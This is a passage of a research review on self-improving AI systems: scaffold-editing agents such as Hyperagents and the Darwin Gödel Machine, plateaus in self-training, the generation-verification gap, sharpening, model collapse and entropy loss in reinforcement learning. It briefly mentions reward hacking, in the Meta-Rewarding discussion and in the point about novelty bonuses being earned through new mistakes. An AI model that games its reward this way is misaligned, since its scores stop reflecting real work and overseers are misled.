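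The paper reasonably points out that even a small lead may matter, because gains are harder to make at higher scores, but this difference isn't evidence of a lead. Five runs per method could easily miss a small advantage, but a large and growing one should have shown up. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which a better improver reaches a certain level sooner and then slows down there. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with a fixed improver, only 0.010 below the score after 200 rounds with an editable one.

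Scores above that level were possible. When the experimenters gave a transferred improver a human-made grader to start from, it raised the test score from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The searches that started from simpler code seem to have slowed before they found everything useful.

*Hyperagents* doesn't claim to show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and it notes that the tasks, models and evaluation were fixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, go further and say that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The transfer experiment is a good reason to doubt the strongest version of this claim, since those improvers did get better at producing improvements on a new task. But nobody has shown that one such gain leads to another of similar size,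 and so on.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to develop optimisation algorithms. One agent edits the algorithm, and a second edits both the first agent's instructions and its own. After 100 steps with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system's algorithms beat human-designed ones on three kinds of optimisation problem. So the approach works in another field, but 100 steps are too few to tell much about whether improvements compound.

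### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

The people who build these systems mostly think that the unchanging model limits how far the systems can improve. Zelikman and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" of STOP, and Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine is inherently limited by its model. The argument is that a better scaffold recovers ability the model already has, such as knowledge it failed to use or correct answers it produced only some of the time. Improvement would therefore stop once the scaffold had recovered all of that ability.

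Repeated attempts are a simple example. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a reliable test picks out correct answers, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, ten attempts raise the success rate from 10% to 65%, and 50 raise it to over 99%. With *p* = 0.0001, the success rate after 50 attempts is only about 0.5%. The scaffold can make occasional success regular, but it helps little with problems the model almost never solves.

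The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results are consistent with this. With the starting scaffold, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 19% and 23%. With the evolved scaffold, they scored 33.0%, 50.0% and 59.5%. The starting scaffold had hidden large differences between the models, and the gain from the evolved scaffold depended on which model used it.

Agents that start out stronger also tend to gain less. The scores in this table come from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. The last column is the share of previously failed problems that the improved agent would solve if it still solved every problem it had solved before.

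| System | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 17.0% | 53.0% | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HarnessFix | 45.3% | 57.3% | 22% |
| MemCoder | 68.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 16% |
| SWE-Pruner | 70.6% | 72.0% | 5% |

Stronger agents gain less partly because they have less room to improve, but they also eliminate a smaller share of their failures. This comparison is only suggestive, since the systems use different models and methods, some scores come from part of the benchmark, and the remaining problems are probably harder.

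A scaffold can also level off because the edits get worse. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, describes an agent behind digital avatars on TaoLive, a live-shopping platform. In each round, AI grouped the agent's failures and proposed edits, and a developer decided whether to keep them. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 92.1 in the first round and reached 92.6 in the second. The next two rounds added rules for rare cases, which made the agent worse on at least one of its two measures, so the developers went back to the second version. The model may have been capable of better results, but adding more rules did not produce them.

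The main reply to the ceiling argument is that a scaffold can add abilities the model lacks. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can call a calculator, and memory can hold facts that were not in the model's training data. In the robotics task in *Hyperagents*, for example, the agents built up notes on which variables the simulator accepts, which stopped them from writing reward functions that failed to run.

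An agent can use extra computation to retry single steps as well as whole attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task in about 35% of attempts. If a test can check each step and the agent gets up to three tries at it, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task 99%. Without the intermediate checks, three complete attempts would produce a success only about 72% of the time. Some of the improvers GPT-4 wrote in STOP used a version of this, working on one function at a time.

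This reply seems right but incomplete. A computer's processor doesn't change either, and people keep finding new uses for it by writing new software. Fixed weights therefore don't imply a fixed limit on what the whole agent can do. For a given budget per task, there is presumably a best scaffold, and a loop that gets close to it has to level off, but a larger budget or a new tool can move that limit.

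The frozen model also has to come up with useful edits and then make good use of them. In STOP, GPT-3.5 failed to come up with useful edits. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) cites a more recent study by Lin and colleagues in which using the edits was the bigger problem. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote scaffold updates as useful as those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. But weak agents rarely used the skills these updates gave them, so more updates would do little to help. One of these agents, Qwen3-32B, loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts.

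### Changing the weights as well

If an agent doesn't use its tools well, one solution is to train it to use them better. Robeyns and colleagues suggested retraining the model on its new tools after each round, and several systems from 2026 change both the scaffold and the weights. In Co-Harness, a separate model revises the scaffold, the agent works with the revised version, and training then adjusts the agent's weights using records of that work.

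*Evo²* (2026) uses a single model to propose changes to the scaffold and interpret the results. The model is then trained on a record of which edits helped, and the updated model guides the next search. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything a frozen model can do, because the model learns from the edits it makes.

The training method affects where the improvement ends up. According to *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, training a model to imitate its own best attempts under an improved scaffold moves the gain into the weights. When reinforcement learning keeps the scaffold's rules in the prompt throughout, the knowledge stays in the scaffold. Keeping it there is useful because, as Ren and colleagues point out, scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse, though weight changes are more stable.

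A stronger model's work is not always good training material. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* describes an experiment in which a weaker model got worse when trained to imitate a stronger model's complete attempts, but improved when trained on its own attempts with the mistakes corrected. Training the weights can therefore raise the limit that a frozen model imposes, but the gains depend on the quality of the training data, much of which the system has to produce itself.

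## Why does a model trained on its own outputs stop gaining?

A model that trains on its own answers can improve only while something separates its better answers from its worse ones. If the model checks its own answers, it removes the mistakes it can recognise from the training data within a few rounds, but further rounds don't remove the mistakes it takes for right answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on school mathematics and found that the gains had nearly vanished after two or three rounds, whether the model had 7 billion weights or 72 billion.

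Each round has the same steps: the model samples answers, something scores them, and training favours the best.

### From an answer key to self-grading

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop to teach a model to reason in steps. They had many questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and they kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, and the model wrote reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on both kinds of reasoning.

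The starting model had to do better than chance, because otherwise few of its outputs were worth keeping. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, couldn't start improving even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right about half the time, and the filter then keeps any bad reasoning that came before those correct guesses.

The answer key in STaR was outside information. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues replaced it with the model's own grades. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times from 0 to 5. Further training made the answer with the highest average grade more likely and the one with the lowest less likely.

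| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length compared with the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first used human examples, so the model trained on its own grades only twice. Its win rate rose by 5.4 points and then by 5.1. Two nearly equal gains can't show a plateau, though they say the effect probably saturates in practice.

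It is also unclear how much the answers improved, because GPT-4 judged them, they more than doubled in length, and longer answers tend to get better grades. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues did prefer the later models' answers. But accuracy on school mathematics fell slightly, and they conclude that the training mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

### The generation-verification gap

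A rise in score after a round of training mixes two things, how well the check picked out good answers and what the training did with them. Song and colleagues isolate the check with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. Let J(*f*) be the average true score of the answers from a model *f*, and let *g* be the model that checks them. Then

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f* after filtering by *g*) − J(*f*)

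The check can also reweight answers, multiplying each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its grade. Filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. If training reproduces the score of the filtered answers to within an error ε, the next model gains at least the gap minus ε.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and checks them itself. It accepts all 40 right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 73% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, a gap of 33 points. If the model is then trained to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions, it will be right 73% of the time.

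In the next round, the model writes only the kinds of answers that passed before. Its check accepts all of them, including the 27% that are wrong, so it trains on the same mixture it just produced. The gap is now zero, and accuracy stays at 73% no matter how many rounds follow.

This plateau depends on the check repeating its mistakes. If the check instead accepted every right answer and a random quarter of the wrong ones, the first round would look the same, with 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones getting through. But a different quarter of the remaining errors would pass each time, so accuracy would rise from 73% to 91% and then to 98%. A check that makes random mistakes could therefore improve a model more than one that always makes the same mistakes.

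In practice, models' checks seem fairly consistent. Song and colleagues had models check the same answers 64 times each, and the larger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time, so a wrong answer that passed once would probably pass again.

### How large the gap is

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues took 128 answers per question from each of about 20 models and had each model check each of its own answers once. They used base models, which have been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. In one kind of check, the model judged whether the answer was correct, and the grade was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". In another, it wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a score. The third was a knockout tournament between answers.

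The table shows GSM8K results for one family of models, Qwen-2. The model scored each answer from 1 to 10 and justified its score.

| Weights (billions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The gap doesn't grow steadily with model size, partly because better models have less room to improve. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gain from filtering on each question by the distance to a perfect score on that question, then averaging over questions.

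With this kind of check, the relative gap tends to rise with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues suggest that each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount to the gap, though that amount differs between model families. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the gap fell from 6.9% at 4 billion weights to 5.5% at 7 billion, so their description of the rise as monotonic is slightly too strong. The pattern also did not hold in two of the three families of assistant models they tried.

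On trivia questions, models of every size gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and checking raised that by less than a third of a percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned who won a particular prize also has no good way to check a guess.

A particular model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in theory. A finished Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, yet filtering helped only some models. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, it raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but the 7-billion-weight model gained nothing. Among models with 70 billion weights, Llama 3.1 gained 5.5 points, while Llama 3 lost slightly. Song and colleagues think most models saw plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little Sudoku.

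### How quickly it closes

Song and colleagues tested the repeated loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, which gave their reasons before accepting or rejecting an answer. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and in four on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The larger models started with higher accuracy but stopped improving after about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

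The gap closed even sooner with the probability check. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it started at about 7 points, compared with 4 for the written verdict, but nearly all of it was gone after one round. Training with the probability check immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions close to 0% or 100%, while training with written verdicts made smaller improvements on most questions. A large gain in the first round is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will keep improving the model.

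Accuracy in the two smaller models rose by more than the gap in the first round because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. Their scores alone would therefore overstate how much they had learned from checking their own work. The same kind of gain made the paper-review results in *Hyperagents* hard to interpret.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training improves a model by concentrating its probability on the answers it already rates highly, a process they call sharpening.

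A model can rate an answer highly without usually producing it. Suppose an answer has two parts, and the model gives the first part a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B. The most likely second part has a probability of 30% after A and 90% after B. A model that always takes the most likely next step starts with A and produces an answer with a total probability of 18%, even though the most likely answer starting with B has a probability of 36%.

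When an answer has only two parts, it is easy to compare every possible answer. With hundreds of parts, there are far too many to compare, and finding the likeliest one is intractable in the worst case. But calculating the probability of any given answer still takes little computation, so a model can sample 50 answers, pick the one to which it assigns the highest probability and train on that. Afterwards it can often give that answer at the first attempt, which reduces the computation needed each time someone asks. Once that answer's probability is above 50%, the model is guaranteed to find it by always choosing the likeliest next part.

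*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies repeated self-rewarding, in which each new model's own probabilities become the reward for the next round. At one setting of the training strength, an ideal round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start at 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is right. If the top-rated answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, accuracy levels off at 70%.

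Sharpening therefore improves a model only if the answers the model rates highly tend to be good. Huang and colleagues assume this and test it separately. They prove only that, under some further assumptions, training can get a model to produce the answers it rates highest.

The most important condition is coverage, meaning that the model must already give its top-rated answer a reasonable probability. Coverage is measured by averaging 1/*p* over the questions, where *p* is the probability of the top-rated answer. This average is 10 if *p* is always one in ten, and a million if *p* is always one in a million. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. A method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid this growth, but only for models with a suitable mathematical structure.

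The model must also be able to represent the sharpened behaviour it is supposed to copy, which isn't guaranteed. The versions based on reinforcement learning also need a clear margin between the best-rated answer and the next one, because otherwise training would have to be extremely precise to separate them.

In the experiments, picking the most likely of 50 answers beat picking one at random for every model and task, but it didn't always beat taking the most likely next step each time. Some models were too weak at a task for their ratings to be very useful. In other cases the method favoured very short answers, which leave little room for reasoning, because every added word lowers an answer's total probability.

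Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% relative to its starting accuracy on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are probably overestimates, because Huang and colleagues trained only on combinations of model and benchmark that had looked promising and reported the highest accuracy reached during each run.

Self-training can also harm calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and sharpening relies on that match. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), the approach used in STaR often has this effect. A later round would then have worse ratings to work with.

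### What a closed loop can't learn

There is a more general argument that self-training has to stop. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. The theorem uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If each model in a series learns only from the one before it, then

I(world; model 2) ≤ I(world; model 1) ≤ I(world; model 0)

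Sampling doesn't get around this, because the random numbers it uses are unrelated to facts about the world. Suppose a shop changed its phone number after a model's training data ended. The model can generate a thousand candidate numbers, rank them and train on the top-ranked ones, but this doesn't make the new number any more likely to rank first.

The argument covers only closed loops, and many loops that look closed take in outside information. STaR used an answer key. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a separate model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training. Ren and colleagues treat learning from outside experience as separate from learning from a model's own demonstrations or evaluations. The inequality sets no such limit on a system that keeps running experiments, because every result can add information.

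Even in a closed loop, the inequality limits only the amount of information, not how much of it a model can use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so learning that they are 83 and 97 adds no information in this technical sense, but finding them takes some work and knowing them is useful.

The axioms of arithmetic already settle whether a given proof is valid, but someone still has to find the proof. A model with a proof checker can search for proofs, train on the ones it finds and use each new theorem as a single step in later proofs. It can then solve problems it couldn't solve before, without any new information from outside. A model can also gain by combining two facts it knows but has never put together. Huang and colleagues similarly describe self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge", which they treat as a matter of computation.

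So the inequality can't explain most of the plateaus in these experiments, although Song and colleagues say that endless improvement is unrealistic because the loop takes in no new information. A school mathematics problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, and a Sudoku puzzle with one solution implicitly contains that solution. A model that levels off below 100% on these tasks is limited by how well it can check answers or by which answers it can produce. Missing information is a much better explanation for plateaus on trivia.

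Deduction has its own limits. The number of possible proofs grows very quickly with their length, as it did for the Gödel machine, and a model that reasons from a false belief can deduce more false ones. A proof checker catches invalid steps, but most subjects don't have an equivalent tool.

### What moves the plateau

Larger models start out performing better and tend to remove a bigger share of their errors by filtering, but over repeated rounds of training on their own outputs they levelled off about as fast as smaller ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about whether much stronger models would keep improving for longer.

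A separate evaluator can help more if it catches mistakes that the model misses. In the 73% example, suppose an outside test rejects 10 of the 15 wrong answers that had passed the model's own check. The model would then train on 40 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which would raise the plateau to 89%. The model would level off again there, because the remaining 5 wrong answers pass both checks.

Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes. The gap grew when the checking model was stronger and shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, presumably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. They also ran the repeated loop with a 7-billion-parameter model writing answers and a 72-billion-parameter model checking them. On some questions, training still concentrated on wrong answers that the larger model accepted, which also made the smaller model's answers less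 varied. That did not happen when they checked against the true answers.

Combining several checks is an option that takes fewer resources. When the 72-billion Qwen-2 model had to approve an answer in three different ways, the gain on GSM8K was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. The combination helps because the checks make partly different mistakes. With the smallest model, the combination did slightly worse than the best check alone because the other two were nearly useless. These gains come from a single round, so they don't show what more rounds would achieve.

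*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the difference between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions as a store of energy that training uses up. Each round's gain is then a fixed fraction of the one before, so accuracy approaches a limit exponentially. Experiments on several models and datasets showed this pattern. More rounds of the same training only bring the model closer to that limit, but the paper argues that a small amount of outside data may raise it by improving the model's ability to check solutions.

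The most ambitious approach is to train the evaluator along with the model. Yuan and colleagues did this implicitly by using the same weights to write and grade answers. The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, even though it got no new grading examples. These gains are small for a test set of 541 examples. On a stricter measure, how often an answer with a perfect grade was also people's favourite, the model improved in the first round and fell slightly in the second.

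Meta-Rewarding, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), trains a model's grading directly. The model writes answers, grades them, and then judges its own grades, and training uses both sets of judgements. According to the survey, this addresses a weakness of the earlier method, in which a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and encourages reward hacking. But the same model still judges the grades, so if it can't identify why an answer is wrong, it may well approve a grade that accepted the answer.

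*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the poor performance of earlier self-rewarding methods in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. A model might accept a long solution that looks right overall but still detect a wrong step when it judges that step alone. If so, judging each step would reveal some of the 15 hidden errors in the example without outside help, because the mistakes were already in the text.

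Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the answers the model produces, so if the model never gets a problem right, there is no correct answer to choose. In work by Qu and others, cited in Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection, models often failed to correct an error even after being told where it was.

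## Does self-training use up a model's variety?

Self-training usually makes a model's answers less varied. This matters because even a perfect evaluator can choose only among the answers the model still produces. When models train on unfiltered output from earlier models, rare content disappears, though keeping the original data prevents most of the damage. Reinforcement learning reduces variety by concentrating a model's output on the answers that earn reward. This problem has no equally simple remedy, and researchers disagree about how much ability the model loses.

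### Copies of copies

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when successive generations of models are trained on model output. A bell curve is enough to show how it happens. Suppose we fit a bell curve to 100 measurements, using their average as its centre and their average squared distance from that centre as its variance. We then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

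Each fit tends to come out slightly too narrow, because its centre is the average of the same 100 values and so sits closer to them than the true centre does. With *n* values per generation,

expected variance after *t* generations = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

With 100 values, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. A typical run ends near 13%; the average is higher because in a few runs the variance happens to grow. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a result showing that, in the long run, the variance goes to zero and the curve shrinks to a single point.

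Rare values disappear first. Only about a quarter of samples of 100 values contain one that is three or more standard deviations from the centre, so the next fit usually has no direct evidence of such values. In a language model, the equivalent might be an unusual word or a rarely used method of proof.

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a preprint in 2023 and a paper in 2024. They trained each model on samples from the previous one. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the tails of the original distribution disappeared.

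Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in most such experiments new data replaced the old, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, error on held-out stories kept rising, and by the eighth generation one model was writing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the fixed reference data that protected the models did not need to be written by people.

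They also worked out the exact error for a chain of simple linear models. The table shows how the error grows relative to the first model's.

| Generation | New data replace old | Same, but each new set is larger | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

When data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … always stays below π²/6, about 1.64. The same sum appears in the bell-curve example, where keeping all earlier values would hold the expected variance above 98% of the original forever.

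Accumulating data gave less protection to a model that generated images of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Even in the linear case, accumulation only limits the damage, and no later model beats the first. None of these experiments filtered the data, as a self-improvement loop normally does, so they don't directly explain why the filtered loops in the previous section levelled off.

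Later papers agree about training only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human data as a simple way to reduce it. The remaining dispute is about mixtures of human and synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of synthetic data caused collapse.

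Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues found that adding more data stops improving the model. A model can avoid the first problem and still have the second, since its error can stay within a limit without continuing to fall. That is still a problem for anyone hoping that a self-training loop will keep improving.

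### Paying for reward with entropy

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and a program checks them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on variety among the answers, but training also reduces that variety.

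The usual measure of variety is entropy, which for each next piece of text is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over all the pieces the model might choose. A choice between two equally likely pieces has an entropy of 0.69, a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06, and a certain choice has zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy falls during this kind of training, and that models which lose more of it also become worse calibrated.

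Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy and the model's score, R:

R = −*a*e^H + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6, reducing entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 33% to 44%, and reducing it further to 0 raises the score only to 50%. Entropy can't fall below 0, so the predicted ceiling is *b* − *a*.

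According to a blog summary of the paper, constants fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the scores for the next 200 to within about 1%. By step 200, about a twelfth of the way through training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in score.

A model with no entropy at all can't learn this way, because every answer in a group would be identical. But a model that gets better at a task also tends to become more certain, so a close fit doesn't show that lost entropy caused the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting results, including an experiment in which researchers deliberately minimised entropy and performance improved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes low-entropy training runs that still made useful progress and another run that kept its entropy while its accuracy rose and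 fell. The predicted ceiling is probably best treated as a forecast for a particular training method.

### What the untrained model can still solve

If training narrows a model's answers, the base model it started from should sometimes solve problems that the trained one misses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

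An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and a 2% chance on each of 40 harder ones. Its pass@1 is 19%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. Training raises the chance to 80% on the 60 easier problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the 40 harder ones. Pass@1 is now 48%, but pass@256 is only 61%. The trained model could still solve the harder problems, but it would typically need thousands of attempts at each.

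With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely to explain the programming results, because each answer has to pass a set of tests.

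They also raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still had wider coverage, so lost entropy explains only part of the difference. Adding randomness after training doesn't restore the particular solutions that training made unlikely.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Their results are good evidence that these runs mostly made existing solutions more frequent, but weaker evidence for a general limit. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so whether a solution was "already there" is a matter of degree. If training raised a solution's chance from one in a billion to one in ten, most people would call that a new ability.

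Greater reliability can also let a model do things that a benchmark of short problems doesn't measure, such as finishing long tasks in which every step has to be right. But the lost coverage is still a problem for a self-training loop, because the next round draws its answers from the narrower model.

### Longer training

The best-known contrary result is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a training run that reportedly uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 2,000 training steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. The run took 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and included entropy controls and occasional resets.

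Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can raise or lower coverage. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics for 200 steps and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

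They also compared the methods the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

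Those methods may not have been new. If the base model uses a method 5% of the time, a batch of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing it, so a second batch from the same model would also contain some methods missing from the first. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen coverage just by making rare methods more common. That seems the most likely explanation for BoxNet too, since the base model could already solve a third of the problems given enough attempts. Training can evidently increase the range of problems a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, but showing that it has created an entirely new method is much harder.

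### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues asked how far such training can go with more computation. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model reaches 80% of that gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. In the study's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

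The ceilings were often well below 100%, so they weren't just a product of measuring in percentages. They also depended on the training setup. Separate programs generate the answers and train the model on them, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, so rounding had caused part of what looked like the model's limit. This fix mattered much less after other parts of the method had improved, which suggests that several changes can remove the same obstacle.

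Longer answers, larger batches of problems and larger models also raised the ceiling. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly training approached it. All the curves assume a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so they can't predict what happens in a loop that keeps finding new problems.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate before the curve starts to bend. Cheng and colleagues fitted their first 200 training steps with an S-curve and with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

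### Attempts to keep the variety

According to the blog summary, Cui and colleagues found that the standard entropy bonus, an extra reward for staying uncertain, was an ineffective remedy, and they looked for the updates that were reducing entropy. Entropy falls when pieces of text that were already likely receive above-average reward, and rises when unlikely ones do. A small share of the text accounts for much of the fall. Their Clip-Cov method skips the update for some of those pieces, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities.

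They compared both with clip-higher, a common adjustment that raises the limit on how much one update can increase a probability. If that limit is 20%, a piece with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, so a higher limit gives unlikely choices more room. The training software's documentation, verl's *Recipe* (2025), gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
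|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The gain of 6.4 points for the larger model is substantial. The documentation claims improvements on every benchmark, but Clip-Cov scored slightly below standard training on the AMC benchmark at both model sizes. The scores come from finished runs, so they don't show whether the methods raised the ceiling or only delayed the plateau. *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov slows some kinds of collapse without preventing them. Khatri and colleagues' initial method already included clip-higher, and they still found a ceiling.

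Another approach is to reward novelty more selectively. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) observes that rare solutions and self-correction tend to appear where the model is uncertain, and adds a capped bonus at those points. The cap matters because a model can easily earn a novelty reward by making new kinds of mistakes.

Training can also target pass@k directly, by rewarding a group of answers if any of them is right. This shifts the effort towards problems the model seldom solves. Raising the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 3% adds nearly 7 percentage points to pass@8, while raising it from 80% to 81% adds almost nothing. This weakens the incentive to give up rare methods in order to perfect common ones. But a group with no right answers still gives the model nothing to learn from.

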